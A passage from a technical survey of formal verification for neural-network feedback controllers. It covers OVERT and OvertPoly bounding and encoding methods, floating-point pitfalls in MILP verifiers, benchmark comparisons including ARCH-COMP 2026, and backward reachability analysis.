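where L and U are piecewise-linear bounds on the sine. Sidrane and colleagues call the result a relational overapproximation. A function assigns one output to each input, while a relation can allow many, here every v₅ in the band above a given v₄. The true value is always among them, so every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the relaxed one. A safety proof for the relaxed system therefore holds for the original too, which was not true of Sherlock's 2018 proofs with a learned plant.

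### Where to put the pieces

Suppose f is convex on [a, b], meaning that it curves upward. Any secant, a line joining two points of the graph, lies above f between those points. Secants through the points x₀ = a, x₁, …, xₙ = b therefore form a valid upper bound. OVERT looks for the points that minimize the area between the secants and the curve. The area under the secants is the sum of

½(f(xᵢ₋₁) + f(xᵢ))(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

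over all n pieces. Only two of these terms contain a given break point xᵢ. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

The slope of the curve at each break must equal the slope of the line joining the two neighboring points.

For x² on [0, 1] with two secants, this condition is 2x₁ = 1, so the break falls at 0.5. A single secant is the line y = x, which is 1/4 above the curve at x = 0.5. The two secants are 0.5x and 1.5x − 0.5, and their largest gap is 1/16. With n secants, the largest gap is 1/(4n²). For x³ the condition gives 3x₁² = 1, which puts the break at 0.577. The second piece is shorter because the curve bends more there.

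The lower bound on a convex function uses tangents, which always lie below it. For a single piece, the best tangent touches the curve at the midpoint m, because the area under a line equals the width of the piece times the line's height at m. Only the tangent at m reaches the greatest height a tangent can have there, f(m). The best break points between pieces are where neighboring tangents meet, so the bound has no jumps. For a concave function, tangents give the upper bound and secants give the lower bound.

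OVERT departs from this optimum by forcing the bounds to touch the curve at both ends of each region where the function is convex or concave. It does this because a function such as the sine is convex in some places and concave in others, and the bounds must join where the curvature changes sign. For x² over [0, 1], two tangents must therefore touch the curve at 0 and 1. They meet at (0.5, 0), which is 1/4 below the curve. Adding a third tangent at 0.5 reduces the largest gap to 1/16.

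Sidrane and colleagues describe their bounds as optimally tight. They prove that the midpoint tangent is best for a fixed piece, but for the break points they show only that the derivative of the area is zero, and report that this was a minimum in the cases they tried. The bounds are sound even if the break points aren't optimal. A numerical solver finds the break points, and if it places one badly, the secants through it are still above the curve. Badly placed tangents may leave a jump in the bound, which OVERT repairs by moving the bound away from the curve.

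The upper bound on x² is harder to encode than the lower bound. The lower bound, made of tangents, requires v to be above several lines at once, which an LP can express directly. The upper bound, made of secants, requires v to be below the larger of 0.5x and 1.5x − 0.5, and choosing between them takes a 0/1 variable. If an LP relaxation drops that choice, the tightest upper bound left is the single secant y = x, which is up to 1/4 above x².

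OVERT uses 0/1 variables for both upper and lower bounds, because it writes every bound in the same form. Each break point has a hat function, which equals 1 at that point, falls linearly to 0 at its two neighbors, and is 0 beyond them. The bound is the sum of these hats, each multiplied by the bound's height at its point. Each hat uses one minimum and one maximum (only a maximum at the ends), and each of these needs a 0/1 variable, as a ReLU does. By this count, a bound with n pieces needs at most 2n such variables.

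### One problem for plant and controller

OVERT encodes the controller in the MILP using a method like that of Tjeng and colleagues, with separate bounds for every neuron instead of a single big M. To find the reachable set, OVERT minimizes and maximizes each state variable at the final step, subject to all the constraints. A plant with n state variables takes 2n optimizations, and the result is a box.

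As a small example of a closed loop, let the plant be x′ = x² + u on the interval [0, 1] and the controller be the one-neuron network u = −0.5ReLU(x).

| Method | Next set | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | [−0.0625, 0.5] | 0.5625 |
| Range of x² plus range of u | [−0.5, 1] | 1.5 |
| OVERT, two secants and three tangents | [−0.125, 0.5] | 0.625 |

The separate ranges combine x² = 0 with u = −0.5, although these values occur at opposite ends of the interval. OVERT's remaining error comes from the tangents and shrinks as more are added.

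In their tests, Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces to keep the largest relative error of every band below 2%. Running time depended much more on the 0/1 variables from the network than on those from the plant, although they had expected finer bands to slow the solver. Precision on the plant therefore took little computation compared with precision on the controller. However, their plants each contain only a few nonlinear functions, while the controllers have 50 to 300 neurons, so the result might differ for a plant with dozens of products.

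### How many steps to keep in one problem

The concrete approach restarts from a new box at every step, which keeps the MILP small but brings back the wrapping effect. For the rotating square, a symbolic query over all eight steps would return the original width because it uses no intermediate boxes.

A symbolic query still depends on the concrete sets. To build the bands for step 7, OVERT needs the range of possible states at step 7, which it gets from a chain of one-step concrete sets. These sets determine the width of the bands but do not restrict the accuracy of the links between steps. If a concrete set is three times as wide as it should be, the same number of secants on x² leaves a gap nine times as large.

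The larger obstacle is the solver's running time. If one step has m 0/1 variables, branch and bound over k steps may have to explore on the order of 2^(km) cases. OVERT therefore combines the two approaches in what Sidrane and colleagues call hybrid-symbolic reachability. It computes one-step sets for a user-specified number of steps, then runs a symbolic query from the last reset point to replace the latest set with a tighter one, and restarts from there. For example, the schedule [5, 10, 5] places symbolic queries at steps 5, 15 and 20.

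For the pendulum with a 100-neuron controller, computing 25 one-step sets took less than four minutes, but the sets were too loose to prove the safety property. Adding symbolic queries at steps 10, 20 and 25 raised the time to just under 12 minutes, and the proof succeeded. On the cruise-control benchmark, by contrast, the one-step sets were already nearly as tight as the symbolic ones. It is hard to know in advance how much symbolic queries will tighten the sets for a given system.

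Choosing the schedule by hand is awkward for the same reason. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, replace the hand-chosen schedule with a time budget. Their algorithm starts at the initial set and runs symbolic queries over one step, then two, then three, and so on. Before each longer query, it estimates whether enough time would remain to finish the whole analysis. If not, it keeps the longest depth it has reached and covers the remaining steps in jumps of that length. Spending most of the effort at the beginning makes sense because early errors have the most time to compound.

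They tested the algorithm on the pendulum, Tora and car problems from the OVERT paper. It produced sets with about the same error as the hand-tuned schedules in 20–70% less time. The algorithm estimates a query's time by assuming it grows linearly with depth. This estimate can be badly wrong, so the algorithm also stops a solver that runs too long. A larger budget usually gave tighter sets, but not always, because a shorter query from a tight starting set can give a tighter result than a longer one from a loose set.

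### Asking about the unsafe set directly

Checking whether the pendulum can fall doesn't require the exact edges of its reachable set. A feasibility query removes the objective from the MILP and adds the unsafe set as a constraint, so the solver looks for any trajectory that starts in the initial set and is in the unsafe set at step k. If none exists, the system is safe at that step. OVERT repeats the query for each step up to the time limit.

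This avoids one source of error, because it never encloses the final set in a box. In the cruise-control benchmark, the gap to the car ahead must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. A box combines the smallest gap with the highest speed, even if no trajectory has both at once. A feasibility query can state the condition as it is. (Bounding gap minus 1.4 times speed as one quantity would also work, and Sidrane and colleagues did this when they computed reachable sets for the benchmark.)

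A feasible answer is harder to interpret because the trajectory the solver returns may be spurious. It can use values inside a band that the real equations never produce. One can check the trajectory by simulating the real plant from the same starting state. If the simulation also reaches the unsafe set, the failure is real. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, since another starting state might still fail. Narrower bands make such cases rarer.

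### The benchmarks

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV and dReal on one pendulum problem (50 neurons, 25 steps) and one Tora problem (75 neurons, 15 steps). NNV propagates sets through the network and the plant. dReal is a general solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, and they used it for feasibility queries.

| Problem | NNV | dReal | OVERT, reachable sets | OVERT, feasibility |
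|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 483 s, no proof | no answer in 12 hours | 99 s, proof | 77 s, proof |
| Tora | no answer in 12 hours | 12,655 s, proof | 232 s, proof | 79 s, proof |

NNV failed in different ways on the two problems. For the first 20 steps of the pendulum, its sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude larger than OVERT's. On Tora, it was tracking nearly two million polytopes by the eighth step because unstable ReLUs kept splitting its sets. The comparison somewhat favors OVERT. NNV handled only continuous-time plants when Sidrane and colleagues ran their tests, so they added discrete-time support. They also did not split the initial set for either tool. They describe their versions of the other tools as naive adaptations.

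OVERT also proved safety on all the other pendulum, Tora and cruise-control problems. Computing the reachable sets took less than 15 minutes except on the two larger Tora problems, which took hours. The largest, whose controller has 300 neurons in three layers, took more than 18 hours. Sidrane and colleagues attribute the long times to the number of weights, which is about 20,000 in that controller. A car controller with 300 neurons in one layer has fewer than 2,000 weights and took less than 15 minutes. The number of state variables had little effect, as the six-variable cruise-control problem took only 1.24 times as long as the larger pendulum problem.

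As a feasibility query, the same Tora problem took less than nine minutes, at least 120 times less than the reachable-set computation. It was faster even though the last feasibility query had all 15 steps and 4,500 ReLUs, while the reachable-set computation never had more than five steps, or 1,500 ReLUs, in one problem. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the network's wide layers make the optimization problems particularly hard.

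The property itself probably contributes to the speedup as well. It requires the first state variable, x₁, to stay between −2 and 2, and the controller hardly influences x₁. The network affects the cart only through the term 0.1 sin x₃, which always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The vector (x₁, x₂) starts with a length of at most 0.99. In each step the update rule multiplies its length by √1.01 and the sine term adds at most 0.01, so after 15 steps the length is still below 1.23. The property therefore holds for every possible controller, and the Tora proofs test the speed of the method more than the safety of the network. A solver may be able to rule out |x₁| > 2 with a very loose approximation of the ReLUs, but it has to analyze them in detail to find the exact range of the arm's angle and speed. The speedup is real, but it might not appear for a property that depends closely on the controller.

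The car results need similar caution. The car had to enter a small goal region within ten steps, and OVERT proved that it does not, because none of the reachable sets touches the goal. But ten steps of 0.2 cover only two units of time, and the car starts almost ten units from the goal at a speed of 1.5, so it would have to average a speed of nearly five to arrive in time. The test shows that OVERT can prove a failure as well as a success, but it provides little evidence about the controller.

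In one smaller experiment, Sidrane and colleagues retrained a 75-neuron Tora controller with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes many of them to zero. This made the reachable-set computation much faster. In another, they replaced the ReLUs of a pendulum controller with 25 tanh neurons and bounded each one like a plant function. The computed sets stayed close to the simulated states, but the researchers don't expect tanh neurons to scale as well as ReLUs.

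### Rounding errors in the proof

All of these proofs assume that the solver calculates correctly. But solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and they accept small violations of the conditions they check. Some of the resulting errors are harmless because they only enlarge the computed set. For example, a solver that allows a constraint to be violated by a millionth includes slightly too many trajectories. Errors matter when they remove real trajectories or place a bound too far in.

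As a first precaution, OVERT shifts each upper bound on the plant up by a small margin ε and each lower bound down by the same margin. In the published pendulum example, the upper bound on the sine peaks at 1.01 instead of 1, which easily covers rounding errors in the break points.

The other precaution is to use the solver's upper bound, which Sidrane and colleagues call the dual bound, as the edge of the reachable set. Branch and bound stops when its best solution and its upper bound are close, so the true maximum may lie slightly above the best solution. Using the upper bound also makes it safe to stop the solver early, as Sidrane points out in *Solving Difficult Reachability Problems in JuMP.jl*. The time-budget algorithm relies on this, and gives the solver more time only if it has no finite bound yet or the gap is still above 50%.

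The dual bound is guaranteed in exact arithmetic, but the solver computes it in floating point too. For an LP that maximizes c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, the bound comes from nonnegative multipliers λ, one per constraint. If Aᵀλ = c exactly, the maximum is at most λ·b, but a solver accepts multipliers that satisfy this equation only approximately. Suppose the problem is to maximize x subject to x ≤ 1, and the solver returns λ = 0.999999. Then λ·b is 0.999999, which is below the true maximum of 1.

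There is a known repair, which uses the fact that

c·x ≤ λ·b + (c − Aᵀλ)·x

for any nonnegative λ, however inaccurate. If each variable has a known range, one can bound the last term and round every operation upward. With x between −10 and 10 in the example, the correction is 0.00001 and the corrected bound is 1.000009, which is valid. OVERT does not do this. A feasibility query is more exposed still, since its only output is the verdict that no solution exists, and there is no dual bound to fall back on. The faster of OVERT's two query types is therefore also the one with less protection against a solver's mistakes.

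Published attacks show that such mistakes happen. Two of them target MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues whose ReLU encoding OVERT adapts. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network in which one neuron adds a huge number ω, subtracts it and adds 1. Double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, so if ω is larger than 2⁵³, adding 1 to it changes nothing. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, while a solver that adds in another order gets 0. This neuron determines the network's output, so the solver misses half of the network's behavior.

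Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 versions of this network with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and all three solvers wrongly reported every version's problem as infeasible. OVERT's experiments use Gurobi, and GLPK is the default in *OVERTVerify.jl*, the public code from SISL, the Stanford laboratory behind OVERT. A weight of 10¹⁶ would look suspicious in a controller, but they also spread it over 50 layers with typical weights of about 2, and the attack still worked in more than 95% of cases. An engineer is unlikely to train such a network by accident, but someone verifying a controller from an untrusted supplier can't rule it out.

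Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used ordinary image classifiers without tampering with them. They adjusted the brightness of an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then made random changes of about 10⁻⁷ to the verifier's worst-case image and ran the network on the result using real hardware. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified despite the proof. They tested five ways of computing the same network on processors and graphics cards, and each produced failures.

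A safety margin does not guarantee a correct result, even though the errors were tiny in all but a few extreme designs. If the computed set stays 0.01 radians away from the unsafe set, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the control input seems unimportant, but Jia and Rinard argue that nobody has proved how large the error can get and that a network's weights can magnify it. An unstable plant can magnify it further over many steps. Looser methods have no guarantee either. CROWN, which Reach-LP uses, did not certify any of the borderline images, but only because its bounds were too loose to prove anything about them, and it also gave a wrong result on a specially built network. Errors can also occur without an attacker. In NNV's pendulum analysis, the sets had grown to around 10⁶ after step 20 and no longer contained the true states.

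Jia and Rinard discuss exact solvers that use fractions, solvers that round every result in the safe direction, and networks restricted to coarsely rounded values. Exact solvers are probably too slow, and rounding in the safe direction works only if the verifier also accounts for the order in which the deployed controller does its additions. If one can prove that rounding never changes the controller's output by more than some d, one can add a disturbance of size up to d to u in the closed-loop MILP, as for the error of a learned plant. This takes fairly little computation and covers the controller's arithmetic, but the solver's own errors must be dealt with separately.

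### The discretized plant and the real one

Even a flawless solver would prove a statement about the wrong system if the update rule does not match the machine. All four benchmark plants are differential equations in their original form. Sidrane and colleagues turn them into update rules by Euler's method, which Everett and colleagues also used for the quadrotor:

x_{t+1} = x_t + Δτ · f(x_t, u_t).

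OVERT's bands enclose this rule, and nothing in the method bounds the difference between the rule and the differential equation.

For the pendulum, Euler's method understates how fast a tilt grows, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Near the upright position and without control, a small tilt in the real pendulum grows by a factor of about 34 over the 25 steps of the test, but by only 27 under Euler's method. A working controller keeps the tilt from growing like this, so the error in the closed loop should be much smaller, but its size is unknown. For Tora, Euler's method overstates the motion. With no coupling to the arm, the cart should swing with constant amplitude, but each step of 0.1 multiplies the amplitude by √1.01. The amplitude would grow by 8% over the 15 steps of OVERT's test and by a factor of 2.7 over the 20 units of time in Sherlock's 2019 test.

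The proofs also apply only at the sampling instants, whereas Sherlock's combination with Flow* covers the time between them. Sidrane and colleagues did not compare OVERT with Sherlock because they consider the two kinds of problem fundamentally different.

Adding a bound on Euler's error to the update rule as a disturbance could, in principle, close the gap. Over one step, the error in a coordinate is at most Δτ²/2 times the largest second derivative of that coordinate. For the pendulum's angle, the second derivative is 2 sin θ + 8u, so with a torque of at most 0.5 the error is at most 0.03 radians per step. A disturbance of that size might be larger than all the errors in the bands combined, and halving the step to shrink it would double the number of controller copies in a symbolic query of the same duration. A more accurate integration rule would be better, but it would add more nonlinear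 terms for OVERT to bound.

Other methods also use OVERT's bands. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses them to work backward from an unsafe set, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) develops them into OvertPoly, which is designed to produce smaller integer programs.

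## OvertPoly: smaller integer programs for some loss of precision

Like OVERT, OvertPoly analyzes a closed loop made up of a discrete-time nonlinear plant and a ReLU controller. OVERT gives every operation in the plant's equations its own variable and constraint, and the solver combines them. OvertPoly combines the bounds before the solver starts, which makes the MILP smaller. Akinwande, Sidrane, Kochenderfer and Barrett describe the method in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, first posted in March 2025. A later revision changed the measured results and how the method handles products.

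### Storing bounds on a grid

In the car benchmark, one position coordinate changes at the rate v cos θ, where v is the speed and θ the heading. Suppose that v lies in [1, 2] and θ in [0, 1]. OvertPoly begins with OVERT's piecewise-linear bounds on the cosine, but stores only their values at the break points. With breaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, valid bounds are:

| θ | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
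| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Straight lines between the lower values stay below the cosine, and straight lines between the upper values stay above it. The speed is already linear, so its lower and upper values are the same, 1 at v = 1 and 2 at v = 2. In the paper, a bounding set is a list of points, each with a lower and an upper value.

The two bounding sets have different inputs, so OvertPoly "lifts" both to a common grid of six (θ, v) points: (0, 1), (0.5, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2), (0.5, 2) and (1, 2). The cosine's values don't depend on v, so OvertPoly copies them to both speeds, and it copies the speed's values to all three headings. If two functions of the same variable have different break points, OvertPoly adds the missing points to each set by linear interpolation.

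The grid has two rectangular cells, and a diagonal cuts each into two triangles. The cells are split because the values at a rectangle's four corners usually don't lie on one plane. Over each triangle, the three lower values define one plane and the three upper values another. The space between the planes is a polyhedron, and these polyhedra together form the polyhedral enclosure. The method uses Delaunay triangulations, in which no grid point lies inside the circle through a triangle's corners. All four corners of a rectangle lie on one circle, so either diagonal is allowed, and the definition requires the bounds to hold for both.

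To add two functions f and g on the same grid, OvertPoly adds their lower values at each point, and likewise their upper values. This is sound because any state in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and applying the same weights to the upper values at the corners gives upper bounds on f and g. The sum of these two bounds is the weighted average of the summed corner values, so that average is an upper bound on f + g. For f − g, the upper value is f's upper value minus g's lower value.

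### Why products need more care

An earlier version of the paper used a similar rule for products. At each grid point, the rule multiplied the bounds of one function by those of the other and kept the smallest and largest results, then interpolated between the grid points as before. The rule is unsound because the product of two weighted averages is generally not the weighted average of the products.

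The car example shows the failure at θ = 0.75 and v = 1.5, where the true value of v cos θ is 1.098. This state is the center of a grid cell, so both diagonals pass through it. Interpolating along either one gives bounds at the center that are the averages of the values at its two ends.

| Method | Bounds on v cos θ at the center |
|---|---|
| Point-by-point rule, diagonal from (0.5, 1) to (1, 2) | [0.975, 1.05] |
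| Point-by-point rule, diagonal from (0.5, 2) to (1, 1) | [1.14, 1.275] |
| McCormick envelope | [0.975, 1.275] |
| True value | 1.098 |

With one diagonal the upper bound is too low, and with the other the lower bound is too high. The earlier version also gave a faulty rule for differences, which subtracted lower values from lower values. The revised version corrects that rule and uses McCormick envelopes for products.

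A McCormick envelope bounds a product by four linear inequalities. If c ≥ c₁ and v ≥ v₁, then (c − c₁)(v − v₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

cv ≥ c₁v + v₁c − c₁v₁,

which is linear in c and v. The other three inequalities follow in the same way from the other combinations of endpoints. With c for the cosine, which lies in [0.54, 1] here, the tightest ones at the center are cv ≥ c + 0.54v − 0.54 and cv ≤ c + v − 1. They need no 0/1 variables, while OVERT bounds a product with two logarithms and an exponential, each with its own break points.

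The envelope loses precision because it ignores how the product curves between the endpoints. Its largest error on either side is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, or 0.115 in the example. In the car benchmark, the initial speed lies in [1.5, 1.51] and the heading in [2.1, 2.11], so the error at the first step is only about 0.00002. The envelope is therefore nearly exact while the computed sets stay small, but the error increases quickly as they grow.

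A common grid, however, grows quickly with the number of variables. With three break points per variable, a function of two variables needs nine grid points, and a function of six needs 729. Each six-dimensional cell can also contain as many as 720 simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. OVERT's separate one-variable bounds avoid this growth, so a common grid makes sense only for functions of a few variables.

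The method also applies to fewer plants than OVERT does. Each update function must consist of sums, differences, products and quotients of one-variable functions. The equations of a double pendulum contain the cosine of a difference between two angles, which must first be expanded with a trigonometric identity. The control input must also enter the update by addition. In a cart-and-pole system it doesn't, because the force is multiplied by the cosine of the pole's angle.

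### From triangles to a MILP

Once OvertPoly has an enclosure, it has to describe it to the solver. The solver must be able to choose any state in the grid, but may interpolate only between corners of the same triangle. Let the grid have points p₁, …, p_d with lower values Lⱼ and upper values Uⱼ, and let there be m triangles. Each point gets a weight λⱼ ≥ 0, and each triangle a 0/1 variable bᵢ. The constraints are:

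- λ₁ + … + λ_d = 1
- b₁ + … + b_m = 1
- λⱼ ≤ the sum of bᵢ over all triangles that have pⱼ as a corner
- x = λ₁p₁ + … + λ_dp_d
- λ₁L₁ + … + λ_dL_d ≤ y ≤ λ₁U₁ + … + λ_dU_d

Exactly one triangle is active, and only its corners can have positive weight. The weights determine the state x and the band that contains the plant's value y.

A one-dimensional example, with line segments instead of triangles, shows why the third constraint matters. At θ = 0.5, the cosine's lower bound is 0.87. Without the constraint, the solver could put half the weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, which also gives θ = 0.5 but lowers the bound to 0.77. An LP relaxation still allows this by setting both segments' variables to one half, so branch and bound has to rule it out.

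A separate MILP encodes the ReLU controller exactly, using the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues. To find the next range of state variable i, OvertPoly minimizes and maximizes

xᵢ + (y + uᵢ + ε)δ,

where uᵢ is the control term, ε a bounded disturbance and δ the length of the time step. The enclosure and the controller share the same x, so the link between state and control survives within a step. OvertPoly can restart from a box after every step or keep several steps in one symbolic problem, as OVERT does.

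### Making the solver's search shorter

Several further changes make the search faster. All except the McCormick envelopes leave the exact optimum of the MILP unchanged, so they do not loosen the result.

The largest reported gain comes from dependency graphs, which record which variables each update equation uses. The car's next x-coordinate depends on its current x-coordinate, heading and speed, so a one-step bound on it needs no enclosure for the y-coordinate. Using this structure cut the running time on the cruise-control benchmark from 186 seconds to 12. That benchmark suits the method unusually well because the network controls only one of the six state variables, the acceleration of the following car. One-step bounds on the other five don't require the network, and the lead car's three variables don't depend on it over any number of steps.

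The saving should be smaller in long symbolic problems for plants such as the car. The car's controller reads the whole state, so the y-coordinate influences the heading and speed after one step and the x-coordinate after two. The graph for two or more steps therefore contains nearly everything.

For the controller, OvertPoly uses CROWN only to compute pre-activation bounds and still encodes every unstable ReLU exactly. On Tora, whose controller has 300 ReLUs, CROWN's tighter bounds reduced the number of unstable ones from 126 to 53. This reduces the worst-case number of combinations of ReLU states by a factor of 2⁷³, or about 10²². The actual speed-up is far smaller because a good solver would discard most of those combinations anyway.

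The researchers also tested strengthening cuts, a type of cutting plane, which sped up the analysis of Tora but slowed the analysis of the car. Mixed results are common with cuts because each cut may reduce the number of subproblems but makes every LP larger.

The last change is a logarithmic encoding of the triangles. In one of the paper's examples, the cosine on [−1, 1] has ten break points and the speed has two, which gives 20 grid points and 18 triangles. The basic encoding uses one 0/1 variable per triangle, so it needs 18. Giving each triangle a binary code reduces this to five, since five bits can distinguish 32 cases. The binary code also makes branching more effective, because fixing one bit can exclude about half of the triangles, while setting one of the 18 variables to 0 excludes only one.

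### The comparison with OVERTVerify and CORA

The researchers compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the implementation of OVERT's reachability analysis, and with CORA, a tool that passes sets through the plant and the network without solving integer programs. CORA describes its sets with polynomial zonotopes, which are images of a box under polynomial maps and need not be convex. The earlier version of the paper gives these times and the volumes of the final sets:

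| Benchmark | OvertPoly time | OvertPoly volume | OVERTVerify time | OVERTVerify volume | CORA time | CORA volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.6 s | 0.0553 | 1.9 s | 0.0553 | 2.9 s | 7.6 |
| Cruise control | 23 s | 0.0038 | 345 s | 0.0112 | 25 s | 616,000 |
| Tora | 24 min | 0.643 | 3 h 47 min | 0.643 | no proof | 603 |
| Unicycle car | 2 h | 0.0000090 | 11 h 8 min | 0.0000099 | no proof | – |

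In this version, OvertPoly was 15 times faster than OVERTVerify on cruise control, nine times faster on Tora and between five and six times faster on the car, and its sets were about the same size or smaller. In the less favorable revised results, OVERTVerify's sets are tighter on every benchmark, although the paper's conclusion still claims a gain in precision. The revised table shows that OvertPoly is 1.8 times faster than OVERTVerify on Tora, but the text describes this as a speed-up over CORA.

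The smaller sets in the earlier version are weak evidence that it was more precise. The researchers attribute the difference on cruise control to an input layer they had to add to the network for OVERTVerify. The car is the only one of the four plants whose dynamics multiply two state variables, so the faulty product rule could have made its set too small. It is unclear whether the code followed the rule as printed.

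The CORA volumes also need careful interpretation, because the researchers used the lowest-precision settings that let CORA settle each property, which shortens its running time but enlarges its sets. They also enclosed each final polynomial zonotope in a box before measuring it, which adds volume that CORA's own analysis would not have to include. On cruise control, CORA verified the property in about the same time as OvertPoly, even though its final volume was more than 100 million times larger. Volume multiplies the errors in all six coordinates, while the property concerns only the gap between the cars and the following car's speed.

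On the pendulum, all three tools reported that the property fails. An over-approximation can prove this only if the set at some time step lies entirely in the unsafe region.

The car is a better test for OvertPoly than it was for OVERT, because OvertPoly's run of 50 steps, or ten units of time, is long enough for the car to reach its goal. Both OvertPoly and OVERTVerify needed a mixture of one-step sets and symbolic problems to prove that the car reaches it. In a separate test with only symbolic problems, OvertPoly solved 13 steps about ten times faster than OVERTVerify.

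The revised version adds a harder plant, a rotating rigid body with three angular velocities and three variables for its orientation. Most of its equations contain products of two or three state variables. OVERTVerify took more than three hours to solve a symbolic problem of three steps, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even for 20 steps. But OvertPoly's sets were far larger. One likely reason is that McCormick errors accumulate when the result of one product enters another, and the wider sets then loosen the envelopes at the next step. OvertPoly makes long symbolic problems solvable on this plant, but its relaxation loses much of the tightness that solving several steps together is meant to provide.

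### Results from the ARCH competition

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between two families of methods. Propagation methods, such as CORA, usually handle more state variables but lose precision, while combinatorial methods, such as OvertPoly, are more precise but take much longer. The yearly ARCH competition for neural network controllers tests how much precision typical benchmarks require, and its recent entrants have mostly been propagation tools.

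Sherlock represented optimization-based verification in the first edition (Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) also lists VenMAS, which encodes closed loops as MILPs, among the earlier participants. The propagation tools CORA and POLAR joined in 2022. None of the four entrants in 2026 encodes the closed loop as a MILP.

The 2026 edition had 12 benchmarks, all with continuous-time plants except an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The organizers ran every tool on the same hardware, and the table gives results for three of them. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Flow*, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models of the plant with zonotopes for the network.

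| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Tora, ReLU controller | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle car | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no verdict | 67 s | 14 min |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 58 min | no verdict |
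| Robot navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | no verdict | no result | no verdict |

CROWN-Reach and CORA settled the most problems, 21 and 20 respectively, counting each controller and starting condition separately. CORA settled one more with a smaller initial set, and JuliaReach settled 15. The fourth tool, immrax, reported six results and was often the fastest, taking 0.12 seconds on cruise control. But it assumes that the network updates the control continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which changes the system. Under that assumption, the single pendulum violates a property that the other three tools proved. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools because the choice of benchmarks favors some over others.

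Given these results, the case for integer programs on small benchmarks looks weak. All three tools verified the car in about ten seconds or less, while OvertPoly took two hours in the earlier version of its paper. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and OvertPoly analyzes an Euler approximation, but the continuous-time proof is stronger because it also covers the time between control updates. CORA verified both Tora and the car in the competition, after failing on the discrete versions of both in OvertPoly's test. The two tests use different control periods for Tora, but the same control period and total time for the car, so CORA's failure on the car may be due more to its discrete-time implementation or its settings than to propagation methods in general.

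CROWN-Reach has nearly the same structure as Sherlock's 2019 method, but it replaces the network with linear bounds instead of a polynomial with a MILP-certified error. It can compute these bounds on a graphics processor, and when they are too loose, it splits the initial set. It used 12 pieces for Tora, while JuliaReach needed 240. It used 640 for the standard navigation controller and 1,024 for the quadrotor. Reach-LP also splits the initial set, and splitting works well here because most benchmarks start from small sets or have only a few uncertain coordinates that matter.

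Training can matter more than the choice of verifier. The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, one trained the standard way on single points and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds.

The networks in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, but two benchmarks remain difficult. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on the first, spacecraft docking, to its nonlinear safety condition, which compares the spacecraft's speed with its distance from the target. The second, a cart that balances a pole, updates its control every 0.02 seconds, so errors can compound over 500 updates in ten seconds. CORA verified it only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension. OvertPoly can't currently handle either system,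 because it supports only ReLU neurons and the docking controller uses tanh, and because the cart's control input multiplies a function of the state.

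## Working backward from the unsafe set: BReach-LP, BReach-MILP and FABRIC

The methods so far start from the initial set and compute where the system can go. One can also start from the unsafe set and compute which states lead into it. If none of those states is in the initial set, the system is safe. This helps when trajectories split to go around an obstacle, and it can sometimes prove safety for all time from a single step. But a neural network generally has no inverse, so the analysis can't simply run the controller in reverse.

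### An obstacle with a route on each side

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, demonstrate the idea on a ground robot that moves in a plane. The controller, a network with 20 neurons, chooses a displacement u, which moves the robot from position x to x + u. The obstacle is a square from −1 to 1 on both axes, and the robot starts in a square of width 1 centered at (−5, 0). The controller steers the robot above the obstacle from some starting positions and below it from others.

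Reach-LP cannot prove that this robot is safe. It computes a convex set at each step, and a convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them. The real reachable set stays in one piece because the controller is continuous, but it bends around the square obstacle.

For a fixed number of steps, splitting the initial set into enough cells would eventually give a proof, because a continuous controller sends a small enough cell to a small set. Rober and colleagues suggest that splitting would work only if a cut ran exactly along the boundary between the two routes, which is too strong. However, the proof might need very many cells, because those near the boundary stretch quickly.

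The backward sets are much easier here because the controller steers away from the obstacle and the few states that lead into it are close by. Rober and colleagues computed them for nine steps in 2.35 seconds, and none touched the initial square. The forward analysis took 0.5 seconds but was inconclusive. They also trained a faulty controller that steers toward the obstacle from some positions. Its fifth and sixth backward sets overlapped the initial set, so the method correctly gave no proof.

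### Outer and inner sets

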